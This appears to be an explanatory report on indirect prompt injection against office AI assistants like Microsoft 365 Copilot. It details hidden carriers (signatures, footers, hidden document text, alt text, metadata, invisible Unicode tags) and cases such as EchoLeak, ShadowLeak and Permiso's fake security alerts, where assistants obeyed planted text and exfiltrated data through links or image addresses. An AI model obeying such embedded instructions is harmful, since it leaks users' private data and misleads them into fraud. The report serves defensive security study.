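# Hidden Instructions for AI Assistants in Email Signatures, Templates, Metadata and Calendar Invites

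## How AI assistants come to follow text that nobody reads

An AI assistant for office work, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a large language model connected to an organization's mail, files and calendars. When the user types a request, the assistant looks up relevant stored material, and the model writes an answer or takes an action such as drafting a reply. Much of that material comes from other people, some of them outside the organization, and it can contain sentences phrased as commands. The model sometimes carries out these commands, even though they are not part of its user's request. An attack that exploits this is called indirect prompt injection, or, in Microsoft's terminology, a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). The planted text is called the embedded instruction, and the message, file, metadata field, calendar event or other item that holds it is called its carrier.

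In early 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that once an application retrieves documents, anyone who can get text into those documents can reach the model without opening the application. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. They tested Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and found that instructions on a web page could steer the sidebar chatbot even when the page did not show them to the visitor. An attacker could leave the text where a search would find it, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. They also warned that an assistant that can read and send email might spread an instruction like a computer worm, and that an instruction copied into an assistant's memory would outlast the session.

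### From a request to the model's input

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarize the week's mail, and the footer of a supplier's message contains an instruction to mention the supplier's new catalogue in any summary. If the assistant followed it, the result would be a nuisance at worst.

Microsoft documents how Copilot handles an employee's request. The office application sends the request to Copilot, which searches Microsoft Graph, the layer through which Microsoft 365 services reach an organization's data. It also searches a semantic index, which stores text as lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Copilot appends what it finds to the request and sends everything to the language model as one prompt, so the model receives the supplier's footer together with the employee's question. Copilot then checks the model's reply against the Graph and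 the index again, and returns an answer to the application along with any command the application should perform.

Copilot can retrieve the message before anyone opens it. The index adds a user's mail in near real time and new files on shared sites daily, and it picks up changes to indexed documents immediately. Because it matches by meaning, an item can come up even if it shares no wording with the user's question. Copilot uses only content that the user already has permission to open, which keeps one employee's assistant out of another's payroll files but doesn't block the supplier's message, since the employee is allowed to read it.

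Before the model receives a message or a file, software usually extracts the plain text. Extraction often discards colour, size and position, so a small grey footer looks much like the opening paragraph. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested the effect on web pages by asking 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different embedded instructions found on the public web, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the displayed page and 0.2% on the server's raw response. The HTML and raw figures are misleadingly low because those inputs were so long that a fifth to a quarter of the runs ended in errors. Snapshots caused few errors, so comparing them with plain text gives a fairer measure of the effect of removing the layout. These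 percentages can't be assumed to apply to email, but office files lose their layout in the same way.

### Why the model has no reliable marker

A language model processes its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) identifies the root problem as the lack of any built-in distinction between instructions to execute and data to read, since all tokens pass through the same attention mechanism. Older software had a similar weakness and largely overcame it. In an SQL injection attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The fix is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never execute the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models cannot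 be fixed this way, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone who lacks its privileges can get it to use them on their behalf.

Developers label the parts of a prompt with tags that mark text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. These tags help, but they are tokens like the rest of the prompt, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) notes that attacker-controlled text can imitate them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

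*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models process the labels internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognize each tag's effect on the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only from the tags. The researchers then gave the models text that was written like a user's request but tagged as tool output. In three of the models, the probes assigned an average probability of 79 to 88% to its being user text, which means the style outweighed the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes showed the least confusion to 70% where they showed the most. If a model obeys the supplier's footer, a correlation this large makes role confusion a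 good candidate for the mechanism.

Whether better training could close the gap completely is a separate matter, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it cannot. Part of the argument imagines an observer who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

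*P* = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations to 1 when the distributions never overlap. Perfect recognition therefore requires zero overlap. At the model's entrance there is always some, since "you" and "should" occur in instructions and in ordinary correspondence and receive the same numbers in both. Deeper in the network, where context has altered those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, and a sceptic would press on that step. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee. A small overlap leaves room for a very small error rate. It does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, that structurally block attention between them, or that leave decisions about tools to a program outside the model.

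### Repetition and low visibility

Repetition and low visibility make some carriers more useful to an attacker than an ordinary message. Normal office routine reproduces the same text repeatedly, with no further effort from whoever planted it. Text has low visibility when software can read it but people either cannot see it or rarely look where it is. The two properties are independent. An email signature repeats with every message and is in plain view, though colleagues stopped reading it long ago. A metadata field, such as a document's stored title or comments, is out of sight but may exist in a single file.

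| Carrier | Repetition | What people see |
|---|---|---|
| Email signature or footer | High: mail software adds it to each message, and replies quote it | Displayed, rarely read |
| Document template | High: each new document starts with the template's text | Mostly displayed, often skimmed as boilerplate |
| Alt text (an image's written description, for screen readers) | Low, unless the image is a logo or other reused picture | Normally not displayed |
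| File metadata | Low, though copies of the file may keep it | Shown only in a properties panel |
| Calendar invitation | High for a recurring event, otherwise low | Title displayed; description usually only after opening the event |

On the public web the two properties often occur together. Khodayari's team searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 embedded instructions. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, and 54 recurring wordings accounted for 95% of the total. Many were in response headers, the technical information a server sends before a page, where a site's operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages with one setting. An organization-wide email footer works in much the same way. Not all of the instructions were hostile. Roughly 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted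 material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors.

### Staying, returning and being copied

An embedded instruction is persistent if it can act again later. It may simply stay in place, as when the supplier's message remains in the mailbox and next month's search returns it again. It can also come back through repeated insertion. If the supplier's mail system attaches the same footer to each new message, deleting the old ones achieves little. The assistant may also copy the instruction into a document, a reply or its own memory, which is the notes it saves and reads again in later sessions. When an embedded instruction makes an assistant copy it into new content, this is called self-replication. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) documents a case in Copilot for Word.

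Some figures on how long embedded instructions stay in place also come from the web. Khodayari and colleagues looked at pages that carried such instructions in October 2025 and had archived copies from a year earlier, and found that 66% already carried them then. Three months earlier, the share was 93%. These figures leave out instructions that were removed before October 2025. When the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions they had found in the pages' visible structure were gone, often because a job listing or a form had changed. Old emails aren't updated in this way, and they remain for as long as the organization keeps them.

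### When an instruction does harm

The footer can do harm only if the assistant retrieves the message, the model follows the instruction, and the assistant is able to do something damaging. Each of these conditions can fail. For example, Microsoft's semantic index leaves out shared and archived mailboxes, so an assistant can't find messages stored there through that index.

The better models now rarely obey simple attacks. In one test by Ye and colleagues, an agent summarized a web page that hid a false user command to upload a secret file. All but one of the models obeyed in 0 to 2% of runs, while the small open model gpt-oss-20b obeyed in 26%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and that they failed in all 129 of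 Anthropic's browser scenarios. Training can make models this much less likely to obey hidden instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that they will refuse. These results are less reassuring for an organization than for one user, because an attacker can write to every mailbox as easily as to one.

David C's rule of thumb for judging potential damage is to ask what the attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. An assistant without tools can still do harm through the person who trusts it. The security company Barracuda described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarizing AI to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. The assistant only had to write the summary for the employee who would send the money.

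Stealing data requires a combination of three conditions that the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. His *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* applies the term to EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider can't steer an assistant that reads confidential mail but nothing from strangers. If the assistant also reads strangers' mail but can't send data out, an embedded instruction can spoil the summary, but the attacker learns nothing. If it can send data out, the instruction can specify which private material the assistant sends. A request to summarize the week's mail meets the first two conditions, since the inbox mixes confidential threads with messages from anyone who knows the address. The outward channel may be easy to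 overlook, because even loading an image from the web means contacting the server that hosts it, and the requested address can carry data. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up of a 2026 security talk, observes that Microsoft 365 Copilot has private data and untrusted text by default, and considers the outward channel the only one of the three that anyone can realistically police.

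### Grading the evidence

Published claims about these carriers range from speculation to incident reports, and a scale of four grades helps to keep them apart.

The lowest grade covers attacks that someone has *warned of*. CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) lists email signatures, footers and document metadata among the places where an attacker might hide instructions, but it demonstrates no attack through a signature. The next grade covers attacks *demonstrated in a laboratory*, on a system the researchers set up themselves, as with the 5,200 web page summaries. Such experiments produce success rates, which the other grades seldom do, but they leave out the filters and permissions of a finished product.

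An attack *demonstrated on a commercial product* has got past all of those defences together at least once. A finding of this grade describes the product as it was on a particular date. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, reports three ways an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click from the victim. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft closed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no use by criminals.

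The top grade, *seen in real attacks*, is for methods found in material that attackers sent. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that Barracuda analyzed in October. The emails carried a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden text that could lead an AI assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not report how many assistants complied. The grade shows that attackers are trying the method, but their success rate could still be close to zero.

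## Hidden text, alt text and file metadata

The text that an extractor takes from a Word document for an AI assistant can differ by whole paragraphs from what a person sees when they open it in Word. A modern Office file is a ZIP archive with separate files for body text, headers, comments, speaker notes, styles and properties. Word, Excel and PowerPoint follow the display rules of a standard more than 5,000 pages long to decide which of this text to show. Extractors skip many of those rules because they collect text without drawing a page.

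In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) compared the text that extractors return from Office files with the text a reader sees. Li put unique marker strings in the places where an Office file can hold text, ran ten widely used extractors on the files, and checked which markers came out. In 19 places (ten in PowerPoint, five in Excel and four in Word), at least one extractor returned text that a reader in the ordinary view would not see. In 12 places, extractors dropped text that a reader would see, such as footers and footnotes. None of the ten extractors matched the reader's view everywhere.

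The PDF format also separates what people see from what software reads. A PDF stores instructions for drawing each page, plus separate information that software uses to extract the text for searching, copying and screen readers. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, note that the PDF standard doesn't require the two to match. They found 25 ways for the displayed page and the extracted text to differ, 11 of which involve hidden text, and tested them on 16 PDF tools and seven commercial AI services. Every method worked on at least one tool, and the services were each vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them.

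The software that reads the file often matters more than the model. In Liu and Ming's tests, three Anthropic models of different sizes failed on the same 15 cases. Google's Gemini 3 failed on 12 cases through its programming interface and on none in its web chat, which apparently read short documents as page images. The web chat also failed with a long document, and the user got no notice that it had changed how it read the file. An organization therefore can't tell from a model's name whether hidden text will reach the model.

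### Text formatted to be invisible

Hidden text alone is weak evidence of an attack because ordinary files also contain it, often for good reasons. Word has a hidden-text setting that authors use for notes to themselves, and Excel users hide rows and sheets that hold working figures. A scanned PDF often has an invisible layer of recognized text that makes it searchable. Text can also be unreadable because it matches the background or is extremely small. In Li's sample of 2,229 real files from government document collections and open-data sites, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text and 6% of spreadsheets had a hidden sheet.

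Common tools extract hidden text along with the visible text. The Word extractors python-docx and markitdown return it as if it were part of the body, and spreadsheet extractors return hidden rows and sheets. For PDFs, Liu and Ming found that the popular free tools PyPDF and PDFMiner returned the hidden text in all 11 cases that used it. Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, tested five of the loaders that feed documents into retrieval systems, using 19 ways of hiding or disguising content in Word, HTML and PDF files. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios.

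Li also tested finished products on a compliance report whose hidden text falsely stated that the company held a security certificate. In October 2026 Li gave the report to four chat assistants and four coding agents, ten times each. The hidden text misled Gemini, Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex every time. Claude Code, which often unpacked the file and inspected its parts, was misled twice, and ChatGPT and Google's Antigravity never were. To confirm that extraction was the cause, Li then gave the extracted text directly to three current models and asked about certificates. All three reported the false certificate in every trial, and none did when the text came from a clean version of the file.

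A hidden false claim is more likely to work than a hidden instruction, though. A model that repeats a false certificate in a summary is still doing what its user asked, but with false information. To obey a hidden instruction, it has to depart from the user's request, which the better models now seldom do. Li's results are strong evidence that hidden Word text reaches commercial assistants, including Microsoft's, but they don't measure how often a hidden instruction would work.

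*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, by Park at the security company Trend Micro, reports that ChatGPT could read and act on text that Word marks as hidden. With code execution switched on, a crafted Word file also made ChatGPT run code and extract the document's contents. Data left the system only in a separate test on Pandora, an agent that Trend Micro built with unrestricted code execution and internet access. OpenAI may have changed how ChatGPT reads Word files since then, which would fit ChatGPT's clean record in Li's trials, but Park's and Li's tests differ too much to be sure.

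People also use hidden text outside laboratories. Li cites press reports of job applicants who hide text in their résumés for AI screening software, and research on academics who hid prompts in manuscripts to influence AI-assisted peer review. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) reviews earlier experiments showing that such prompts can change AI reviewers' scores, decisions and written comments. Invisible formatting therefore qualifies for the top grade of evidence, *seen in real attacks*, although the targets here were screening and reviewing tools. The self-replicating Copilot for Word case that En Klype Salt documented also used hidden text.

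### Alt text

Screen readers read alt text aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index pictures. Alt text normally doesn't appear on the page, but anyone can open the panel that shows it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, therefore counts accessibility fields as hidden or visible depending on the view in which a person inspects the file, including any assistive technology. A screen reader, for example, would read an instruction in alt text aloud.

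Some extractors return alt text, as markitdown did for pictures on slides in Li's tests. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through web content, uses a test pipeline that reads the title and description stored inside SVG drawings. PDF has a related accessibility feature, replacement text, which tells software what a stretch of the page says. Five of Liu and Ming's 16 tools used it during extraction. All five can also display a PDF, while the six tools built only to extract or convert text ignored it. Among the commercial services, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 were vulnerable to attacks through replacement text.

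There is much less evidence about how models respond to instructions in alt text. Li's compliance report included a second false claim, a vendor approval, in a drawing's alt text, but the published success rates cover the whole document, so the hidden text may account for all of the successes. On the public web, Khodayari and colleagues found only one image element among 15,387 embedded instructions. Alt text has been shown to reach the extracted text, but none of these studies isolated its effect on an assistant.

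### Comments and speaker notes

Comments hold colleagues' remarks on a draft, and speaker notes hold what a presenter plans to say. Unlike text hidden by formatting, users often want an assistant to read them. An assistant may summarize a presentation much better if it has the notes, because each slide may contain only a few words.

Li found speaker notes in 71% of 312 presentations and cell comments in 5% of 917 spreadsheets. PowerPoint's slide show omits the notes, but markitdown extracts them, along with hidden slides and text placed outside the slide's edges. At least one extractor also returned cell comments that the ordinary view leaves out. An attacker benefits from how common speaker notes are, because a filter that flagged every presentation with notes would flag most presentations.

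Li did not use notes or comments in the attacks on finished products, so the evidence for Office files shows only that notes and comments can be extracted. Web pages also have comments, which programmers leave in the code and browsers never display. Khodayari and colleagues found 675 embedded instructions in them. *CrackedPDFs* cites work on AI agents in which HTML comments were missing from the displayed page but present in the raw text the model received.

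### Document properties and image metadata

Office files and PDFs store properties such as author, title, subject and keywords, which archives and search tools use to sort the files. Photographs store the camera model, the date and sometimes the location or a caption. Lists of prompt injection risks regularly include these fields. For example, tianpan.co's *The Document Is the Attack* (2026) says that standard parsing libraries extract these fields, which are "often fed directly to models".

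The first half of that statement is plausible. One of Li's ten extractors, docx2python, is advertised as able to extract a Word file's properties. But an application must also put the extracted field into the model's prompt, and a library's ability to read a field doesn't show that any assistant does this. Li lists document properties as a place where a file can hold text but gives no result for them. Liu and Ming mention metadata as a carrier that earlier researchers used in document attacks, but their own 25 cases don't include it. There is better evidence for several obscure fields that people rarely think of as metadata.

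| Field | Evidence that it reaches extracted text or a model |
|---|---|
| Names of shapes on a slide | Shown: markitdown returns them (Li) |
| Text on a slide master, the layout behind a set of slides | Shown: markitdown returns it (Li) |
| Defined names in a spreadsheet, which label ranges of cells | Shown: some extractors return them (Li) |
| Title and description inside an SVG image | Shown in a researchers' test pipeline (*Hidden-in-Plain-Text*) |
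| Web page metadata | Present whenever a model receives the page's full HTML; 221 embedded instructions found there (Khodayari and colleagues) |
| Properties of Office files and PDFs | Mostly assumed: often listed as a risk, not measured by Li or by Liu and Ming |
| Metadata of photographs | Assumed: Chang and colleagues take it as given in an example |

The photograph example comes from an interactive demonstration in which Chang and colleagues place an instruction in the metadata of an email attachment. They state that the example assumes the assistant can read that metadata, and that it shows the behaviour the attacker intends, not a recorded run. The assumption may fail in practice because a model processes an image's pixels and receives the metadata only if other software adds it to the prompt as text.

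In Trend Micro's work on images, Park shows that a model such as GPT-4o can read text in an image that looks blank to a person. The text is in the picture itself, where it is too faint to notice, so this is not evidence about metadata. Deleting the image's metadata would not remove the text.

An organization can use a harmless version of Li's method to test whether its own assistant reads file properties. It puts a made-up word in a file's properties and asks the assistant whether the word occurs in the file.

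### Characters that do not display

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that are invisible on screen. Some control the text around them, for instance by switching the writing direction where Arabic meets English. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and 130 of them had no visible effect. Other programs might show some of these as symbols or gaps.

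Non-displaying characters stay hidden without any formatting. White text becomes visible once an extractor discards its colour, but a non-displaying character is itself text, so it can pass through extraction and remain invisible to anyone who checks the result on screen. The model still receives it, because its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can represent such characters. One group, the tag characters, duplicates the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks in a form that almost no font draws. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models read tag characters as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. The paper uses them to mark assignment briefs so that teachers can tell when a student has pasted one into a chatbot and handed in the reply.

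A model might decode such text unprompted or only after someone has explained the encoding. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) is designed to distinguish these cases, with test conditions ranging from no hint to complete decoding rules. A model that needs the rules poses less risk to an office, since there is no reason for an ordinary assistant's system prompt to include them.

The best-known case in a commercial product mainly shows how hidden text can carry data out. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, published in August 2024, describes an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's other messages and write what it found into a link in invisible characters. The link looked normal, and clicking it sent the data to the attacker. The researcher reported the full attack to Microsoft in February 2024, and it had stopped working by July.

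A more recent case does use the characters to carry the instruction. Chang and colleagues describe how a researcher added invisible tag characters to a legitimate skill, a file of directions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. When a user invoked the skill in Claude, the hidden text directed Claude to run a command the attacker had chosen. Non-displaying characters therefore receive the grade *demonstrated on a commercial product*. However, the user had chosen to install the skill, and an assistant may be more suspicious of a file from a stranger.

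### What the public web shows

The largest count of low-visibility instructions comes from public web pages, because anyone can inspect them. In their April 2026 study of 1.2 billion web addresses, Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches by hand, checking similar ones in groups. About half of the 31,206 matches were harmless, often because the page was a tutorial or news article about such attacks. The 15,387 confirmed instructions are a minimum, since the search could miss unusual wording, other languages and text inside images. Confirmed instructions were rare, appearing on 9,676 pages in the main crawl, or about one in 124,000.

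Roughly 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display: 7,887 in response headers, 1,996 in structured data meant for search engines, 675 in comments and 221 in page metadata. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers reloaded those pages, 2,939 of the instructions were still there, and styling hid 92% of them from view.

Much of this text reached so many pages through automation. A page template repeats its text on every page built from it, and a server setting repeats a header across a whole site. One wording appeared on 1,463 pages on only two sites. Another appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 sites, which looks more like many operators copying the same text. The few dozen wordings behind most of the cases therefore spread in both ways, some through software and some from person to person. Site operators were responsible for 81% of the instructions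 in the main crawl. Most of the rest came from third parties, such as employers posting job advertisements, and less than 2% came from users' comments.

Such settings tend to stay in place, which may help explain why 77% of the archived pages already had an instruction six months earlier. The number of such pages may also be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious instructions on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025.

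Most of these texts would be of little use for attacking an office assistant. Thousands were defensive, and 8,894 were meant to disrupt AI systems, nearly all by making them produce nonsense. (Some had more than one purpose.) The disruptive texts were aimed mainly at programs that collect web pages in bulk. Only 13 texts tried to extract secrets or system prompts.

Models also rarely obeyed the planted instructions in tests, following them in 81 of 5,200 summaries. The smallest models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8%, or about 24 of 300 runs. Larger models given plain text complied in 2.4 to 3.4% of runs. The researchers attribute the lower rates on the other formats to markup, which shows the model where an instruction was hidden, whereas in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence.

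For instructions that survive extraction, the plain-text rate may be higher than the 3.9% average. Only the raw response included the server's headers, so an instruction stored solely in a header was absent from the plain-text version and couldn't have worked there.

Web pages are indirect evidence about company files. A site operator may hide instructions to keep bots away, but a supplier sending a price list doesn't have that motive. No comparable count exists for documents inside organizations.

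### Whether hiding an instruction helps it succeed

Hiding text from people helps an attacker, but it doesn't necessarily make models more likely to follow that text than visible text. Chang and colleagues classify attacks along nine dimensions, including whether the instruction is visible or hidden. They call an instruction hidden if the assistant receives it but the view a person would inspect omits or conceals it. Of the six publicly documented attacks they examine, only one, a skill containing invisible characters, is hidden. The nine benchmarks they review, which researchers use to compare defences, also consist mostly of visible attacks.

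The researchers did not compare success rates for hidden and visible placement, but they showed that a narrow set of tests can mislead. None of 40 attacks from a standard benchmark worked on GPT-5.6 Luna without added defences, but 17.5% worked after the researchers altered three properties other than visibility. Visibility could matter as much or not at all. The researchers say it matters for oversight, because a person who approves a document before the assistant reads it can't object to a sentence that the screen doesn't show. A program that scans the full file can still read that sentence.

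Hiding text could backfire on the attacker if a model notices that it is hidden. The closed-source models in the web study pointed out the planted instruction in 25% of runs, compared with 5% for the small models. In six runs, however, a model identified the instruction as malicious and still followed it.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment with a similar result. Two versions of an algebra quiz looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second also had invisible text in its PDF text layer, including a sixth problem (a quadratic equation) and requests addressed to an AI, such as one to identify its maker and version. Claude and Codex each received both versions in separate sessions, with a plain request for a complete worked answer sheet.

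Both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly. Neither carried out the other hidden requests. Claude noted that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and said it had included the answer for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, then solved the extra problem.

The two assistants seem to have ignored the text that looked like a command and accepted the text that looked like more of the quiz. Howard worries that hidden content can expand what an assistant treats as its job without looking like an attack. Each assistant was run only once on each version, which is too few runs to estimate a failure rate. But coincidence is unlikely, because neither assistant added a sixth problem to the control quiz, which had only five.

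## Email bodies, signatures and footers

An email can hold the same kinds of hidden text as a Word file or a PDF, and anyone who knows an employee's address can send one. Emails also often include a signature, which the sender sets up once and the mail program inserts into each new message. Many organizations also use a server to add a footer to every outgoing message, with the company's address, a confidentiality notice or an advertisement. The sender doesn't see this footer while writing, and the copy in the Sent folder may not include it.

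Replies multiply these blocks because most mail programs quote the previous message beneath the new one. Suppose a supplier and an employee exchange ten messages, taking turns and starting with the supplier, and only the supplier's mail has a footer. The first two messages contain one copy of the footer each, the next two contain two each, and so on up to five each in the last two. The exchange holds 30 copies, 15 of them in the employee's messages, so deleting everything from the supplier would remove only half.

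Each time the assistant reads the footer, the model has another chance to obey an instruction in it. If the probability of obeying is *p* at each reading, and the readings are independent, the probability of obeying at least once in *n* readings is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 1%, the probability that the model follows the footer at least once in fifty readings is about 39%. This is an upper estimate because the readings aren't fully independent. A model that ignores a footer once will probably ignore it again unless the user's request, the surrounding text or the model itself has changed.

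Because people rarely read footers, a new sentence in one could also go unnoticed for months.

But these advantages are smaller than they look. An outsider who emails a company once delivers only one copy of the footer, and could have put the same text in the body. Repetition helps only if the correspondence continues, or if the attacker has taken over the mail settings of a firm the recipients already trust. Someone with that access has simpler ways to do harm, such as sending false invoices from real accounts. Fixed text is also easy to search for once someone notices it.

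Signatures stay at the lowest grade of evidence, *warned of*. CrowdStrike warned about them without demonstrating an attack, and the reports on EchoLeak, on the two Copilot flaws fixed in 2026 and on that year's phishing campaigns don't describe one that used an automatically added signature or footer. The evidence for attacks through email bodies is much stronger, and some of it concerns text at the very end of a message, where a signature would be. The model receives a signature as part of the body, so these results probably apply to signatures too.

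### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) presents the flaw as a case study. The attacker is an outsider who has no account at the organization and cannot ask Copilot questions. The victim is an employee who uses Copilot at least occasionally and has a Copilot that can read their mail and files.

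The outsider sends the employee one email that contains an embedded instruction. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot then retrieves the email along with internal material and follows the instruction. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains some of the internal data. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and the request sends the data to the outsider.

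Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to follow a link or approve anything. The attack works only if the employee uses Copilot, but an organization that pays for Copilot expects its staff to use it.

Reddy and Gujral describe defences that Microsoft had at several of these steps. An injection classifier checked for instructions aimed at the assistant, a filter removed certain links from answers, and browser rules stopped Copilot's window from loading content from unapproved sites. EchoLeak got past all of them. Each defence checked one stage for signs of trouble, and none prevented an outsider's text from influencing an answer that contained internal data. The remedies they propose include access control based on where a piece of text came from.

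According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in its hosted service and knew of no exploitation against customers. EchoLeak therefore has the grade *demonstrated on a commercial product*. Microsoft's 2025 fix closed one route, but in 2026 the three ReLeak attacks again used email to make Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything.

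ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that gathers material from many sources to write a report, had the same weakness as Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an attack on it called ShadowLeak, in which the user had connected the agent to Gmail and the web. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated tests.

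In ShadowLeak, the agent contacted the attacker from the provider's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring software. Organizations may therefore be unable to detect and report such attacks, which makes "no known exploitation" less reassuring.

### Text at the end of a message

The security company Permiso came closer than Aim Security to testing a footer, by adding text to the end of emails and asking Copilot to summarize them. Its *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where an employee can request a summary: the Summarize button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside an Outlook message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting app.

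In the simplest test, a short email with an obvious instruction at the end, Copilot detected the instruction and refused to write a summary. The results were less predictable when the email was longer and more like ordinary correspondence. The Summarize button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes one that included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused to follow it, but sometimes followed it, depending on the email program. Copilot in Teams complied the most, producing a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end.

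Permiso doesn't give the number of trials, so its comparison shows that the interfaces differed but not by how much. Even so, the difference means that testing Copilot in only one interface can be misleading. An administrator who saw Copilot refuse a planted instruction in the Outlook chat pane could wrongly conclude that the same message was harmless in Teams.

Permiso's researchers then used the appended text to make Copilot include a false security alert with a link in its summary. They argue that employees have learned to distrust alarming emails but not alarming summaries, which appear in a Microsoft panel with Microsoft's formatting. This is plausible, although they did not test it on employees. TechSpot reported a similar weakness in Google's Gemini summaries of Gmail messages in July 2025. By then, Gmail's mobile app was producing such summaries automatically.

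In a more serious version, Copilot looked up the employee's recent Teams messages while summarizing the email and put material from them into the attacker's link. If the employee clicked the link, the material would go to the attacker. Permiso calls this a risk of one-click data theft but adds that success depends on the employee's permissions, how the interface displays links and the organization's other security controls.

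Permiso reported the problem to Microsoft on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft traced part of the cause to how certain email programs displayed and handled links, which suggests that the fix at least partly addressed links, not only the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. Microsoft finished distributing the fix on 11 March and published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 the next day. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists the flaw as "Not Exploited" and rates exploitation as less likely.

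In August 2026, *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, by Gibney of the security company Forcepoint, described an experiment with text hidden in almost the same place, between the last line of an email and the sign-off. The experiment was a laboratory demonstration that used invented data and a temporary Microsoft account.

Gibney built a simple summarizer for Outlook. It joined each email's headers and body into one string and sent it to claude-haiku-4-5, a small Anthropic model, with a brief request for a summary. The recipient saw 537 characters of text, but the model received 1,009, including 472 that made up the planted instruction and its accompanying false details. Neither the mail system nor Outlook removed the hidden text.

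Before the test, Gibney wrote down which details would indicate success or failure. The summarizer then processed a clean email and an altered one ten times each. All ten summaries of the clean email named the right contact and deadline. Those of the altered email all omitted both and gave a false date and an invoice amount more than five times the real one. None mentioned that the email contained contradictory figures, so a reader would have had no reason to check.

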